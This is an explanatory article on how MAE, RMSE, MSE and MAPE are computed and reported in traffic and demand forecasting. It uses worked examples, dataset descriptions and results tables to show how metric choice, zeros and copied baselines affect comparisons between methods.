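# Forecast error metrics: how MAE, RMSE, MSE and MAPE should be reported, and why some methods lack one in a comparison

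## The four metrics and the tables in which they appear

A forecast error metric is a number that summarises how far a set of forecasts were from what happened. Researchers who model road traffic, taxi and bicycle demand or shop sales mostly use mean absolute error (MAE), mean squared error (MSE), its square root (RMSE) and mean absolute percentage error (MAPE). LibCity's *Evaluator Introduction*, the guide to a software library for traffic prediction, lists all four for traffic flow, traffic speed and on-demand services. A paper that proposes a new model usually reports some of them in a table with a row or column for each method, where the method with the lowest error ranks best.

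Forecasters have long disagreed about which of these metrics to use. When Hyndman and Koehler (2006) reviewed the field in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, most textbooks recommended MAPE. It had also been the primary measure in the M-competition, a 1982 contest between forecasting methods. But a 1998 textbook that Hyndman co-wrote had already warned against using MAPE in some circumstances.

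### Forecasts, test sets and baselines

A forecast in these papers is one number for one place and one future time, such as 190 vehicles passing a certain sensor between 8:00 and 8:05. The forecast error is the actual value, observed at that time, minus the forecast. In the section *Evaluating forecast accuracy* of their textbook, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos explain that "error" here means the part of the observation that the method could not predict, not a mistake.

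The horizon is how far ahead the forecast looks. Road data usually come in five-minute steps, and the common task is to forecast the next hour (12 steps) from the previous hour. *Exploring Progress in Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses this set-up for the traffic part of its benchmark of more than 45 models. Errors normally grow with the horizon, so a score is hard to interpret without it.

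Errors count only when measured on the test set, which is data that the model did not see in training. Li, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Diffusion Convolutional Recurrent Neural Network*, introduced DCRNN, a model that passes information between sensors along the road network. They trained on 70% of each recording, used 10% for validation (choosing the model's settings) and tested on the remaining 20%. Their Los Angeles data set has 34,272 time steps and 207 sensors, so the test set has roughly 1.4 million actual values, and one reported MAE averages about that many errors.

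A baseline is an earlier or simpler method whose score is compared with the new method's. Li, Yu and colleagues include the historical average, which forecasts each value from the same point in earlier periods. On the Los Angeles data its MAE is 4.16 miles per hour at every horizon, because it ignores the latest readings. ARIMA, a classical statistical model, scores 3.99 at 15 minutes but 6.90 at one hour, while DCRNN scores 2.77 and 3.60. Including the historical average lets readers see that ARIMA does much worse at one hour than a plain average, as well as worse than DCRNN. Forecasting slides from DHIS2, a health-data platform, list the lack of simple baselines as a common fault in evaluations.

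### The formulas and a worked example

Write yᵢ for an actual value, ŷᵢ for its forecast and n for the number of scored points, the test points over which the metric averages. Then:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|

MSE = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

RMSE = √MSE

MAPE = (100%/n) Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ| / |yᵢ|

Taking absolute values or squares keeps positive and negative errors from cancelling. The following example uses five vehicle counts from one sensor, ranging from a busy period to a nearly empty road.

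| Actual value | Forecast | Absolute error | Squared error | Error as % of actual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 190 | 10 | 100 | 5.0% |
| 150 | 160 | 10 | 100 | 6.7% |
| 80 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 12.5% |
| 10 | 15 | 5 | 25 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 36 | 300.0% |
| **Mean** | | **8.2** | **72.2** | **74.8%** |

The MAE is 8.2 vehicles. The MSE is 72.2 squared vehicles, a unit that is hard to picture, and its square root, the RMSE, is 8.50 vehicles. The MAPE is about 74.8%, of which 60 percentage points (300% divided by five) come from the last row, where the forecast missed by six vehicles. The miss of ten vehicles in the top row adds one percentage point. If the last actual value had been 0 instead of 2, the MAPE would be undefined because it would require dividing by zero.

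The n in these formulas is often smaller than the number of points in the test set. *VaryST* (2026), a paper on spatio-temporal forecasting, gives the same formulas for MAE, RMSE and MAPE but computes them only at observed positions, averaged over all 12 horizons. Shao and colleagues also sum over observed samples only. The rule that excludes the other points is called a mask, and road data need one because of how broken sensors appear in the data.

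### The usual test data

The same few public data sets appear in many papers, and they differ considerably in how many zeros they contain and what a zero means.

| Data set | Quantity | Size | Period | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA | Road speed, mph, every 5 minutes | 207 sensors | Mar–Jun 2012 | Missing readings, 8.11% of the data |
| PEMS-BAY | Road speed, mph, every 5 minutes | 325 sensors | Jan–May 2017 | Missing readings, 0.003% of the data |
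| PEMS04 | Vehicles per 5 minutes | 307 sensors | Jan–Feb 2018 | Some are sensor outages |
| PEMS08 | Vehicles per 5 minutes | 170 sensors | Jul–Aug 2016 | Some are sensor outages |
| NYC-Taxi | Trips per grid cell per 30 minutes | 200 cells | Jan–Mar 2015 | At least half of all values |
| NYC-Bike | Trips per grid cell per 30 minutes | 200 cells | Jul–Aug 2016 | At least half of all values |
| M5 | Units sold per product, store and day | 30,490 series | Jan 2011–Jun 2016 | About 60% of all values |

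The sizes and dates of the four road datasets come from a table in *DSTCGCN* (2023), another traffic model paper. For PEMS-BAY, the table lists 52,116 five-minute steps, which make 181 days, but its dates, 1 January to 31 May, cover only 151. Li, Yu and colleagues, who released the data, give the same dates but describe the period as six months, which matches the step count. The discrepancy doesn't affect how models rank, but it shows how papers can repeat a detail without checking it.

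Zeros in the speed data are almost never real speeds. *Graph Convolutional Networks for Traffic Forecasting with Missing Values* (2022) treats them as missing values, and notes that the data provider had already interpolated most of the gaps in PEMS-BAY. This interpolation explains the contrast in the percentages, which come from *Graph Markov Network for Traffic Forecasting with Missing Data* (2019). If a dead sensor records zero and a model forecasts 60 mph, the 60 mph difference is not a forecast error, so Li, Yu and colleagues exclude missing values from all their metrics.

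Zeros are harder to interpret in flow data. PEMS04 and PEMS08 contain flow, speed and occupancy (the share of time that a vehicle covers the sensor), though many papers forecast only the flow. Hamad, Mutahir and colleagues (2026), in *A Sparsity Analysis of Traffic Forecasting Architectures*, point out that some failures, such as communication outages, appear in these data as erroneous zeros. But a count of zero vehicles in five minutes can also be correct, for example on a quiet road at night, and the two cases can't be distinguished from the value alone. *GAS-PFN* (2026), which tests a traffic model on six road data sets, masks every zero in them, including any true ones. *DSTCGCN* instead fills missing data by linear interpolation.

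Zeros in the taxi and bicycle data are real counts. Researchers divide New York into a grid of 10 by 20 cells and count the trips in each cell every half hour. *An Effective Dynamic Spatio-temporal Framework with Multi-Source Information for Traffic Prediction* (2020) gives 22,349,490 taxi trips over 60 days. Spread over 200 cells and 2,880 half hours, that is 38.8 trips per value, which matches the mean in *Demand Forecasting from Spatiotemporal Data with Graph Networks and Temporal-Guided Embedding* (2019). That paper also gives a maximum of 1,149 and a median of 0, so at least half of the values are zero. The bicycle data have the same median and a mean of only 4.52. *Adapting to Skew* (2023) maps the taxi pickups and shows why there are so many zeros, since pickups are concentrated in Manhattan and around the airports and are sparse elsewhere. Counts at single bicycle stations also contain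 many zeros, and *Predicting Citi Bike Demand Evolution Using Dynamic Graphs* (2022) reports a MAPE for them but calls it a bad indicator of accuracy.

Finally, the retail sales data come mostly from M5, a forecasting competition on Walmart data with 3,049 products in ten stores and a horizon of 28 days. Most products in most stores do not sell every day. *Combining Probabilistic Forecasts of Intermittent Demand* (2023) reports that about 60.1% of the values are zero, counting each series only from its first sale. Zeros before the first sale may mean that the store did not yet stock the product, as *Feature-based intermittent demand forecast combinations* (2022) observes. The same study classes 22,206 of the 30,490 series as intermittent, meaning that long gaps separate the sales. *Accuracy-Preserving Stability Regularization for Large-Scale Retail Demand Forecasting* (2026) therefore drops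 MAPE on M5 and reports a weighted percentage error, WAPE, instead.

### How a results table comes together

Researchers who publish a results table have sometimes, but not always, run every method in it themselves. Li, Yu and colleagues, for example, describe the settings of their own baselines, and their table reports three metrics for seven methods on two data sets at three horizons, with none of the 126 values missing.

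Running every method takes a lot of computation, though, and later papers often copy published results. *Wavelet-Inspired Multiscale Graph Convolutional Recurrent Network for Traffic Forecasting* (2024) takes every result except the new model's directly from earlier papers, and states this. *On the importance of stationarity, strong baselines and benchmarks in transport prediction* (2022) marks each borrowed result with an asterisk. *Minimalist Traffic Prediction* (2023) cites official results where they exist, runs the published code where they do not, and prints "N/A" where neither produced a number.

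Other copied results are not labelled as such, but their rounding can give them away. The 2017 DCRNN paper reports MAPEs of 7.3%, 8.8% and 10.5% on METR-LA at 15, 30 and 60 minutes. *Dynamic Graph Convolutional Recurrent Network for Traffic Prediction* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2021) and *A Time Series is Worth Five Experts* (2024) both list these as 7.30%, 8.80% and 10.50%, while neighbouring rows have genuine second decimals, such as 7.62%. The MAEs agree exactly in all three papers. A new training run would be unlikely to produce the same figures with a zero at the end each time, so the later papers very probably copied the row.

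Copied scores do not always come from the paper that introduced the model. STGCN, a widely used traffic model, was not tested on METR-LA or PEMS-BAY in its original paper. *Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Latent Graph Inference* (2022) takes STGCN's scores on both datasets from the Graph WaveNet paper, which ran STGCN as a baseline for its own model.

A table put together in this way can easily end up with holes, which authors usually print as a dash. *Channel-Independent Federated Traffic Prediction* (2025) is a good specimen. It proposes Fed-CI, a model for federated learning, where several parties train one model without pooling their data. For each baseline its authors print the better of two results, their own reproduction or the published one. Here are six of the ten methods in their comparison on PEMS04 flow, with five parties, 24 steps of input and 12 of forecast:

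| Method | RMSE | MAE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 37.43 | 23.95 | 17.03% |
| LSTM | 37.32 | 23.85 | 17.22% |
| FLoS | 42.84 | 28.64 | – |
| FedGTP | 41.33 | 25.62 | – |
| CNFGNN | – | – | – |
| Fed-CI | 29.03 | 17.78 | 12.75% |

According to the caption, a dash means that the original paper has no results for the setting and that the attempt to reproduce the method fell short of its published performance. That explains the empty row for CNFGNN, but not the missing MAPE for FLoS and FedGTP, which have an RMSE and an MAE, so someone did obtain forecasts from them in this setting. MAPE could also be calculated on this data, at least as the Fed-CI paper computed it, since the GRU, LSTM and Fed-CI rows all have one. FLoS and FedGTP have clearly higher RMSE and MAE than Fed-CI, but the table contains no evidence that their MAPE is higher too.

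What, then, does a dash mean, and what may a reader conclude from a table that has them?

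## What each metric rewards

Metrics often rank methods in the same order, but not always, so a reader can't reliably guess a missing rank, shown as a dash in the table, from the numbers beside it. The forecast with the lowest expected MAE usually differs from the one with the lowest expected RMSE, and the forecast with the lowest expected MAPE is usually smaller than both.

As an extreme case, Gneiting (2009) simulates 100,000 days of a volatile asset value in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*. One forecaster, the statistician, knows the process that generates the values and forecasts their true average for each day. Another, the optimist, forecasts 5 every day, and a third, the pessimist, forecasts 0.05 every day.

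| Forecaster | MSE | MAE | MAPE (1 = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 |

The pessimist ignores all the data and still has the lowest MAE and MAPE. (The MAPEs are so large because some asset values are almost zero, which the next section covers.) The statistician forecast the mean, but the median is the right forecast when the score is absolute error. In this simulation the median is 0.455 times the mean, and forecasting it gives an MAE of 0.86, well below the pessimist's.

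### The best forecast under each metric

Suppose that a forecaster knows every possible outcome Y and its probability, and has to name a single number x. For the squared error, the expected score splits into two parts:

E(Y − x)² = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − x)²

The variance does not depend on x, and the second part is zero when x equals the mean, so the mean minimises MSE. It also minimises RMSE, because taking the square root does not change which forecast scores lowest.

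Raising the forecast x by a tiny amount d moves it d further from every outcome below x and d closer to every outcome above it. The expected absolute error therefore changes by d × [P(Y < x) − P(Y > x)]. It falls while more of the probability lies above x than below, and rises after that, so it is lowest at the median, where the two probabilities are equal.

MAPE divides each absolute error by the actual value. If the outcomes are all positive and have probability density f, the expected score is:

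E[|Y − x| / Y] = ∫ |y − x| · (1/y) f(y) dy

The expected absolute percentage error is the expected absolute error with each outcome y weighted by f(y)/y instead of f(y). The same balancing argument applies, so the best forecast is the median after weighting each outcome by 1/y. Gneiting calls this the (−1)-median and proves a more general result for any weight that depends only on the outcome. The weighting moves probability towards small outcomes, so the (−1)-median is never above the ordinary median.

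The best point forecast depends on the error metric, as Kolassa (2020) argued in *Why the "best" point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure*, a commentary on the M4 forecasting competition. A later commentary, *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022), uses the example of a gamma distribution, a skewed distribution of positive values, with a mean of 2. The best forecast is 2 for MSE, about 1.678 for MAE and about 0.693 for MAPE, roughly a third of the mean.

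The commentary then adds up two such series, as a retailer would add up the sales of two shops. If the two are independent, the best forecast of the total under MAPE is 2.674, but the best forecasts for the two shops sum to only 1.386. Under MAE the figures are 3.672 and 3.356. Under MSE both are 4, because the mean of a total is always the sum of the means. If a retailer tunes each shop's forecast for MAPE, the shop forecasts will not sum to a sensible regional forecast, even if each one is optimal.

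### A lognormal example

A quantity has a lognormal distribution if its logarithm follows a bell curve. The distribution is a common model for quantities that are always positive and occasionally very large. If the median is 100 and the standard deviation of the logarithm, σ, is 0.5, about two thirds of outcomes fall between 61 and 165.

The mean of a lognormal is its median times exp(σ²/2), which is 113.3 here. Weighting the outcomes by 1/y produces another lognormal, whose median is the original median times exp(−σ²), or 77.9. The following table gives the expected scores of all three forecasts under the same distribution.

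| Forecast | RMSE | MAE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113.3 (mean) | **60.4** | 44.7 | 50.5% |
| 100 (median) | 61.8 | **43.4** | 43.4% |
| 77.9 ((−1)-median) | 70.0 | 47.5 | **38.3%** |

Each forecast has the lowest error in one column. The three forecasters have the same information about the outcome, but a reader who saw only the MAPE column would think the third had a much better model than the first, because its error is 12 percentage points lower. The same reader would rank the third forecaster last after seeing only the RMSE column.

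The differences are large because the outcome is uncertain. With σ = 0.1, the best forecasts under RMSE, MAE and MAPE would be 100.5, 100 and 99.0, so the choice of metric would make little difference. With σ = 1, they would be 164.9, 100 and 36.8. The choice therefore matters more for quantities that are skewed and hard to forecast, such as sales of a single product, than for the speed of free-flowing traffic five minutes ahead.

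*What Is the Best Point Forecast?* (Rostami-Tabar, 2026) plots another lognormal series, with best forecasts of about 4.5, 2.5 and 1, and describes the last as close to the mode, the most likely value. The (−1)-median of a lognormal is exactly its mode, but this doesn't hold for distributions in general. In the gamma example above, the mode is 1 and the (−1)-median is 0.693.

### Why low forecasts do well on MAPE

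MAPE favours low forecasts because the percentage error of an under-forecast can't exceed 100%, while that of an over-forecast has no limit. Demand and traffic forecasts are not negative, so the lowest possible forecast is zero. If the actual value is 100, a forecast of zero has an error of 100%, a forecast of 300 has an error of 200%, and a forecast of 1,000 has an error of 900%.

*Error measures*, a chapter of the demand-forecasting textbook by Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Enno Siemsen, uses rolls of a fair die to show that MAPE favors low forecasts. The average roll is 3.5, and forecasting 3.5 every time gives a long-run MAPE of 71%. A forecast of 4 gives 81%, 3 gives 61% and 2 gives 52%. The best forecast is 2 because MAPE weights the six faces by 1/1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. These weights total 2.45, and the running total passes half of that at the second face.

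*A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection* concludes that choosing between methods by MAPE systematically favors those whose predictions are too low. *Error measures* warns that someone who understands this could cut every forecast the software produces by, say, 10%. In the lognormal example, cutting the median forecast from 100 to 90 adds no information about the outcome, but it lowers the MAPE from 43.4% to 39.9% while raising the MAE from 43.4 to 44.2.

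A method with a better MAPE than another but a slightly worse MAE may be more accurate on small values, or it may just forecast lower. None of the three metrics keeps the sign of the errors, so a results table usually doesn't show which explanation is right unless it includes the mean error.

### When the best forecast is zero

MAE has a similar problem when the data contain many zeros. If the outcome is more than 50% likely to be zero, its median is zero, so a forecast of zero has the lowest expected MAE.

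Raising a constant forecast from zero to a small amount c increases the absolute error by c in every period with no sales and reduces it by at most c in every period with sales. If most periods have no sales, the total error therefore rises. Steve Morlidge points out in *Forecasting Performance Evaluation and Reporting*, a chapter of the handbook *Business Forecasting*, that this is true regardless of the size of the sales.

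A product that sells nothing on six days out of ten and 1, 2, 5 and 12 units on the other four has mean sales of 2 units a day.

| Constant forecast | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | **2.0** | 4.17 |
| 2 (mean) | 2.6 | **3.66** |

The forecast of zero has a clearly lower MAE than the other forecast, although a shop that used it to order would never have any stock. The other forecast has the lower RMSE. MAPE can't be computed for either because some of the actual values are zero.

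The pattern is common in retail. *Error measures* shows simulated demand series with averages of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6 units per period. All three follow a Poisson distribution (the standard model for counts of independent events) and have a median of zero. The median of Poisson demand is zero for any average up to about 0.69, which on daily data includes a product that sells four units a week, or about 0.57 a day. Switching to a scaled metric does not help, because scaling does not change which forecast scores lowest on a given series. WAPE divides the MAE by the mean actual value, and MASE, the mean absolute scaled error, divides it by the error of a simple forecast that repeats past values.

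The taxi and bicycle data also have a median of zero, but that median covers all cells and hours, so it only makes zero the best *constant* forecast for the whole grid under MAE. A model that knows the cell and the time of day works with a much narrower range of outcomes, and the median for a cell in midtown Manhattan at 8:30 on a weekday is surely far above zero. MAE rewards such a model for forecasting zero only where the outcome is still mostly zero given everything the model knows, as for a slow-selling product in one store or a quiet bicycle station at night.

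### What MAE and RMSE tell when read together

MAE and RMSE summarise the same errors, and a simple identity connects them. The variance of any quantity is the mean of its squares minus the square of its mean. Applied to the absolute errors, this gives the relation that Brassington (2017), in *Mean absolute error and root mean square error*, uses to compare the two metrics:

RMSE² = MAE² + Var(|error|)

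In the previous section's example of five vehicle counts, the absolute errors were 10, 10, 10, 5 and 6, so the MAE was 8.2 and the MSE 72.2. The MSE equals the square of the MAE (67.24) plus the variance of the absolute errors (4.96).

Because the variance of the absolute errors can't be negative, RMSE is never below MAE, and the two are equal only if all errors have the same size. The blog post *MAE and RMSE* (2016) shows that RMSE is at most MAE × √n, where n is the number of scored points, and reaches that limit when one point accounts for all of the error. On a test set with 1.4 million values, √n is about 1,180, so the limit is very loose. Both bounds can help spot errors in printed tables.

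When RMSE is much larger than MAE, the model makes many small errors and a few large ones. For comparison, RMSE is about 1.25 times MAE if the errors follow a normal distribution around zero, and about 1.41 times MAE if they follow a Laplace distribution around zero, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Traffic models have higher ratios. *Spectral Adaptive Graph Transformer for Efficient and Scalable Traffic Forecasting* (Ghaffari, Pirttikangas and Gilman, 2026) reports an RMSE of 6.35 and an MAE of 3.13 for STGCN on METR-LA, a ratio of 2.0. The ratio is 2.2 on PEMS-BAY and about 1.6 on PEMS08 flow. A likely reason for the higher ratios on METR-LA and PEMS-BAY, which contain speed data, is that traffic moves at a steady speed most of the time and then slows suddenly, which the models often miss.

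The same table has two models that MAE and RMSE put in opposite orders. TESTAM and STAEformer are both recent models based on attention, a mechanism by which a model learns which sensors and times to draw on. These are their results on PEMS04, with the mean and standard deviation over three training runs:

| Model | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| TESTAM | **18.73 ± 0.03** | 31.45 ± 0.18 |
| STAEformer | 19.13 ± 0.16 | **30.67 ± 0.22** |

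Both differences are larger than the spreads. By the identity, the standard deviation of the absolute errors is about 25.3 vehicles for TESTAM and 24.0 for STAEformer. These values are approximate because the printed figures are averages over runs. So TESTAM is closer on average, but its large errors are more frequent or larger. The better choice depends on the user, and a traffic control centre that mainly worries about rare, badly wrong forecasts might well choose STAEformer.

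Researchers have long disagreed about whether MAE or RMSE is better. *Advantages of the mean absolute error (MAE)* (Willmott and Matsuura, 2005) calls RMSE an inappropriate and misinterpreted measure of average error, while *Root mean square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)?* (Chai and Draxler, 2014) argues against dropping it. *Root mean square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)* (Hodson, 2022) considers the choice a false dichotomy because RMSE is the natural metric for normal errors and MAE for Laplacian ones. Judging by the ratios above, the errors of traffic models are neither normal nor Laplacian, which is a decent reason to report both metrics.

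Uneven errors do not always reflect the quality of the model. *Error measures* gives an example in which ten actual values alternate between 10 and 12. One forecast is always 11, and the other follows the zigzag but is always 0.5 too low. The zigzag forecast is better on both metrics, with an MAE of 0.5 against 1 and an MSE of 0.25 against 1. If one of the actual values changes from 10 to 20, the zigzag forecast still has the better MAE (1.5 against 1.8), but the flat forecast has the better MSE (9 against 11.25). This reversal is informative if the 20 was a real surge in demand, but misleading if it was a recording error. Checking the largest errors therefore helps before trusting a small difference in RMSE.

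### A reversal between MAE and MAPE

The table by Ghaffari and colleagues also contains a reversal that involves MAPE. They ran eight earlier models and their own on six data sets, with one shared data pipeline and one shared implementation of the metrics, masked the missing readings, and averaged over the 12 horizons. This rules out many of the usual explanations for odd numbers in a table, such as a baseline score copied from a paper that used a different mask. On PEMS08 and PEMS07, which both record flow, the results for PDFormer, an attention model, and the older STGCN are:

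| Data set | Model | MAE | RMSE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS08 | PDFormer | **15.27 ± 0.82** | **23.99 ± 0.25** | 14.94 ± 3.37% |
| PEMS08 | STGCN | 16.66 ± 0.07 | 25.85 ± 0.06 | **11.15 ± 0.31%** |
| PEMS07 | PDFormer | **22.96 ± 0.68** | **35.08 ± 0.52** | 14.71 ± 0.69% |
| PEMS07 | STGCN | 23.54 ± 0.59 | 36.71 ± 0.50 | **10.48 ± 0.70%** |

On PEMS08, PDFormer's MAE is 1.39 vehicles lower than STGCN's, but its MAPE is 3.79 percentage points higher. Among the nine models, PDFormer ranks fourth on MAE, third on RMSE and last on MAPE.

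The standard deviations weaken this considerably. Ghaffari and colleagues list PDFormer on PEMS08 among the unstable baselines and advise readers to treat differences smaller than the standard deviations as ties. The MAPE difference of 3.79 is only slightly larger than PDFormer's standard deviation of 3.37. With three runs per model, a t-test on the reported figures gives p-values of about 0.19 for the MAPE difference and 0.10 for the MAE difference, so neither is significant at the usual 0.05 level.

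Still, a single bad run can't fully explain why PDFormer's MAPE is worse than STGCN's. PDFormer's three runs have a mean of 14.94 and a standard deviation of 3.37, so at least two of them must have been worse than STGCN's average of 11.15. If the third was as low as that average, the other two must have been near 17.

PEMS07 offers better evidence of a reversal, but only between RMSE and MAPE. PDFormer's MAPE is worse by 4.23 points, about six times either model's standard deviation, so the gap is very unlikely to be chance. Its RMSE is lower by 1.63, about three times the spread. The MAE difference of 0.58 is a tie by the paper's own rule.

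PDFormer can have smaller errors than STGCN in vehicles but larger errors in percent only if more of its error falls on points where the actual flow was low. Most likely, it forecasts too many vehicles on quiet roads or at night, where being off by ten vehicles is a large percentage error, and does better than STGCN when traffic is heavy. This is a guess, because the table doesn't break the errors down by flow. It would fit the results on PEMS04, where PDFormer has the best MAE, RMSE and MAPE of all nine models and so evidently did not have this problem.

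### What an omitted metric can hide

Without the MAPE column, the PEMS08 results would make PDFormer look like a clear improvement on STGCN. Leaving out MAPE on flow data typically hides poor forecasts at low values, because they add little to an average error measured in vehicles. If RMSE is missing, readers can't see occasional large misses, and TESTAM looks better than STAEformer on PEMS04 with no sign of a trade-off. If MAE is missing, a high RMSE is hard to interpret, since it could come from errors that are all somewhat larger or from a few extreme ones.

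Such omissions are common outside traffic research too. Gneiting found 32 papers that scored forecasts in the 2008 volume of the *International Journal of Forecasting*. Of these, 21 used squared error, 10 absolute error, 8 percentage error and 4 something else, so at least 21 of the 32 must have used only one kind of measure. In companies, by contrast, three surveys from 1995 to 2007 found that between 44% and 52% of respondents used percentage errors and at most 10% used squared errors. A forecasting method that scores well in a journal may therefore be judged by a different measure in a business.

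Metrics usually agree on how methods rank, so the choice between them may rarely matter. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* (2021) reports a large empirical study that found only small discrepancies between the rankings under different measures, and the smallest were between measures of the same type. In the PEMS08 table, the eight models other than PDFormer are in the same order on MAE and MAPE, so guessing a missing MAPE rank from the MAE would have worked well for most of them.

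That study looked at average ranks, which can hide a reversal between two methods on one data set, and readers of a results table usually care about that comparison. The metrics are least likely to agree when the scores are close, when the outcomes are skewed or often near zero, and when the methods had different training objectives. Training on squared error teaches a model to forecast the mean, while training on absolute error teaches it to forecast the median. Ghaffari and colleagues, for example, train their model on absolute error for the speed data and on a mixture of squared and absolute error for the flow data, and train each baseline as its reference implementation does.

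A model can also win a comparison unfairly when it is the only one trained for the metric being reported. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir write in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) that they regularly come across papers in top machine-learning venues that compare methods by MAE when only the proposed model was trained on absolute error. The rivals were all trained on squared error, so they forecast the mean, while MAE rewards forecasts of the median. Adding an RMSE column is an easy check, because the rivals were trained for that metric. If the new model also wins on RMSE, its training objective doesn't explain the win.

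## Why MAPE breaks down near zero, and what is used instead

MAPE divides each error by the actual value, which causes problems at or near zero regardless of how the models were trained. If an actual value is exactly zero, MAPE is undefined. If some actual values are small, a few points can account for most of the average. If the quantity can come arbitrarily close to zero, the expected MAPE can be infinite, in which case the average does not converge however much data a researcher collects.

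### Actual values of exactly zero

If one actual value is zero, such as the traffic on an empty road, the whole MAPE is undefined because that point's percentage error requires dividing by zero. Most software then returns infinity if the forecast was above zero, and "not a number" if the forecast was also zero, even though that forecast was correct.

Zeros turn up in count data more often than the average count suggests. Suppose that vehicles pass a sensor at random, with a mean of five per five-minute interval, so that the counts follow a Poisson distribution. Any one interval is empty with probability e⁻⁵, or about 0.67%. A day has 288 intervals, so the probability of at least one empty interval is

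1 − (1 − e⁻⁵)²⁸⁸ ≈ 86%.

With a mean of ten vehicles per interval, the probability that a sensor has at least one empty interval on a given day drops to 1.3%. But across 170 sensors and 12 days, about the size of the PEMS08 test set, the expected number of empty intervals is 27. Real roads have more zeros than this because the flow is not constant. A road that averages ten vehicles over the whole day may average one at three in the morning, and then 37% of the intervals at that hour are empty.

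A series of intermittent demand is practically certain to contain zeros, which leave MAPE undefined. In *Foundation or Formula?*, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) compared TimesFM-3, a large pre-trained forecasting model that Google released in August 2026, with five classical methods. They generated 7,200 series from nine known random processes, so that TimesFM-3 could not have seen the data before, and held back the last 12 steps of each series as the test. In one process, demand occurs in only 30% of periods. MAPE was undefined for all of its series, as expected, since the probability that 12 such periods contain no zero is 0.3¹², or about one in 1.9 million. The MAPE comparison therefore excluded the process on which the error measures disagreed most. The other eight processes have levels well above zero, which the researchers ensured by adjusting two of them before producing any forecasts.

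Zeros can also be among the most informative points in the data. Caicedo, González and colleagues (2023), in *Share, Collaborate, Benchmark*, forecast daily passengers at 147 stations of Bogotá's bus rapid transit system from 2018 to 2021. During that period, a month of national protests and the start of the COVID-19 pandemic closed stations without warning, and a closed station records zero. They judged MAPE inadequate for these data. They also argued against dropping the zeros, because a closed station affects the stations that are still open. Masks, thresholds and small added constants are the usual ways to compute MAPE on such data, and the next section covers how they affect the result.

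### A few small values

MAPE can be computed whenever no actual value is zero, but it may mainly reflect errors on a small part of the data. Suppose 95% of the scored points on a road have an actual value of 200 vehicles and an error of 20, while the other 5% have an actual value of 2 vehicles and an error of 4. The MAPE is 19.5%, and the low-count points contribute 10 of those 19.5 percentage points.

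| Points | Actual value | Error | Contribution to MAE | Contribution to MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 200 | 20 (10%) | 19.0 | 9.5 points |
| 5% | 2 | 4 (200%) | 0.2 | 10.0 points |
| All | | | 19.2 | 19.5% |

The nearly empty intervals contribute 1% of the MAE but more than half of the MAPE. Halving the busy-hour errors from 20 vehicles to 10 would lower the MAPE to 14.75%. Halving the night-time errors from 4 vehicles to 2 would lower it slightly more, to 14.5%, although hardly any road user would notice the change.

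Readers can often detect this problem from the printed scores. Dividing the MAE by the MAPE gives the harmonic mean of the actual values, weighted by absolute error. This is roughly the size of the actual values at the points that contribute most to the MAPE. For the five vehicle counts in the first section, it is 8.2 / 0.748, or about 11 vehicles, although the mean count is 88.

In *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026) illustrate the instability of percentage errors with 8,760 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Seoul. The model had an MAE of 14.6 bicycles, which is 2% of the average of about 700 rentals an hour. Its MAPE was 16.6%, about eight times larger, because the same error is a larger percentage of the small counts in quiet hours. This MAPE is still far below the 74.8% for the five vehicle counts.

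The same paper reports a MAPE of 3.4872% and an MAE of 0.0216 for a household's electricity use, and presents these as another case in which small denominators inflate minor errors. But a MAPE of 3.5% is low, so the electricity data are a poor example of the problem. The MAPE would be high if 3.4872 were a ratio, which equals 349%, but it is very probably a percentage, as printed. The usual target in this data set is the household's active power, which never falls below 0.076 kilowatts, so an MAE of 0.0216 can't produce a MAPE above 28%.

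### Why the average may never settle

Collecting more data normally makes an average more reliable. That fails for MAPE if the outcome Y has a positive probability density at zero, meaning that values very close to zero are about as likely as other small values. Suppose that the density is at least c > 0 between 0 and some small δ, that the forecast is x > 0, and that δ is at most x/2. Then the error is at least x/2 for every outcome below δ, and

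E[|Y − x| / Y] ≥ ∫₀^δ (x/2) · (1/y) · c dy = (cx/2) ∫₀^δ dy/y = ∞.

The last integral is infinite because the integral of 1/y is a logarithm, which diverges as y approaches zero. This holds for any forecast above zero, however good it is. A forecast of exactly zero always has an error of 100%, so its expected MAPE is 100%. That is infinitely lower than the expected MAPE of any other forecast, which is the most extreme form of MAPE's bias toward low forecasts.

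For positive outcomes Y and a forecast x above zero, the expected MAPE is finite exactly when the average of 1/Y is finite, because |Y − x| / Y and x/Y never differ by more than 1. That average is finite for the lognormal and gamma examples in the previous section, but infinite for the exponential distribution, a standard model for waiting times. *Mean Absolute Percentage Error for regression models* (2016) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a finite expected MAPE when the forecast depends on other variables, and proves that a best forecast exists under those conditions.

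An infinite expectation sounds abstract, since any actual test set gives a finite number. But the number depends on how large the test set is. Suppose that the outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 and the forecast is always 50. The MAE settles at 25. The MAPE keeps rising:

| Scored points | Typical MAPE |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 365% |
| 10,000 | about 480% |
| 100,000 | about 595% |

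"Typical" here means the median over many test sets of that size. Each tenfold increase in test set size adds about 115 percentage points to the median MAPE, and the MAPE on a single test set can be far higher if one outcome is very close to zero. The same forecast would have clearly different MAPEs in two papers that used test sets of different lengths.

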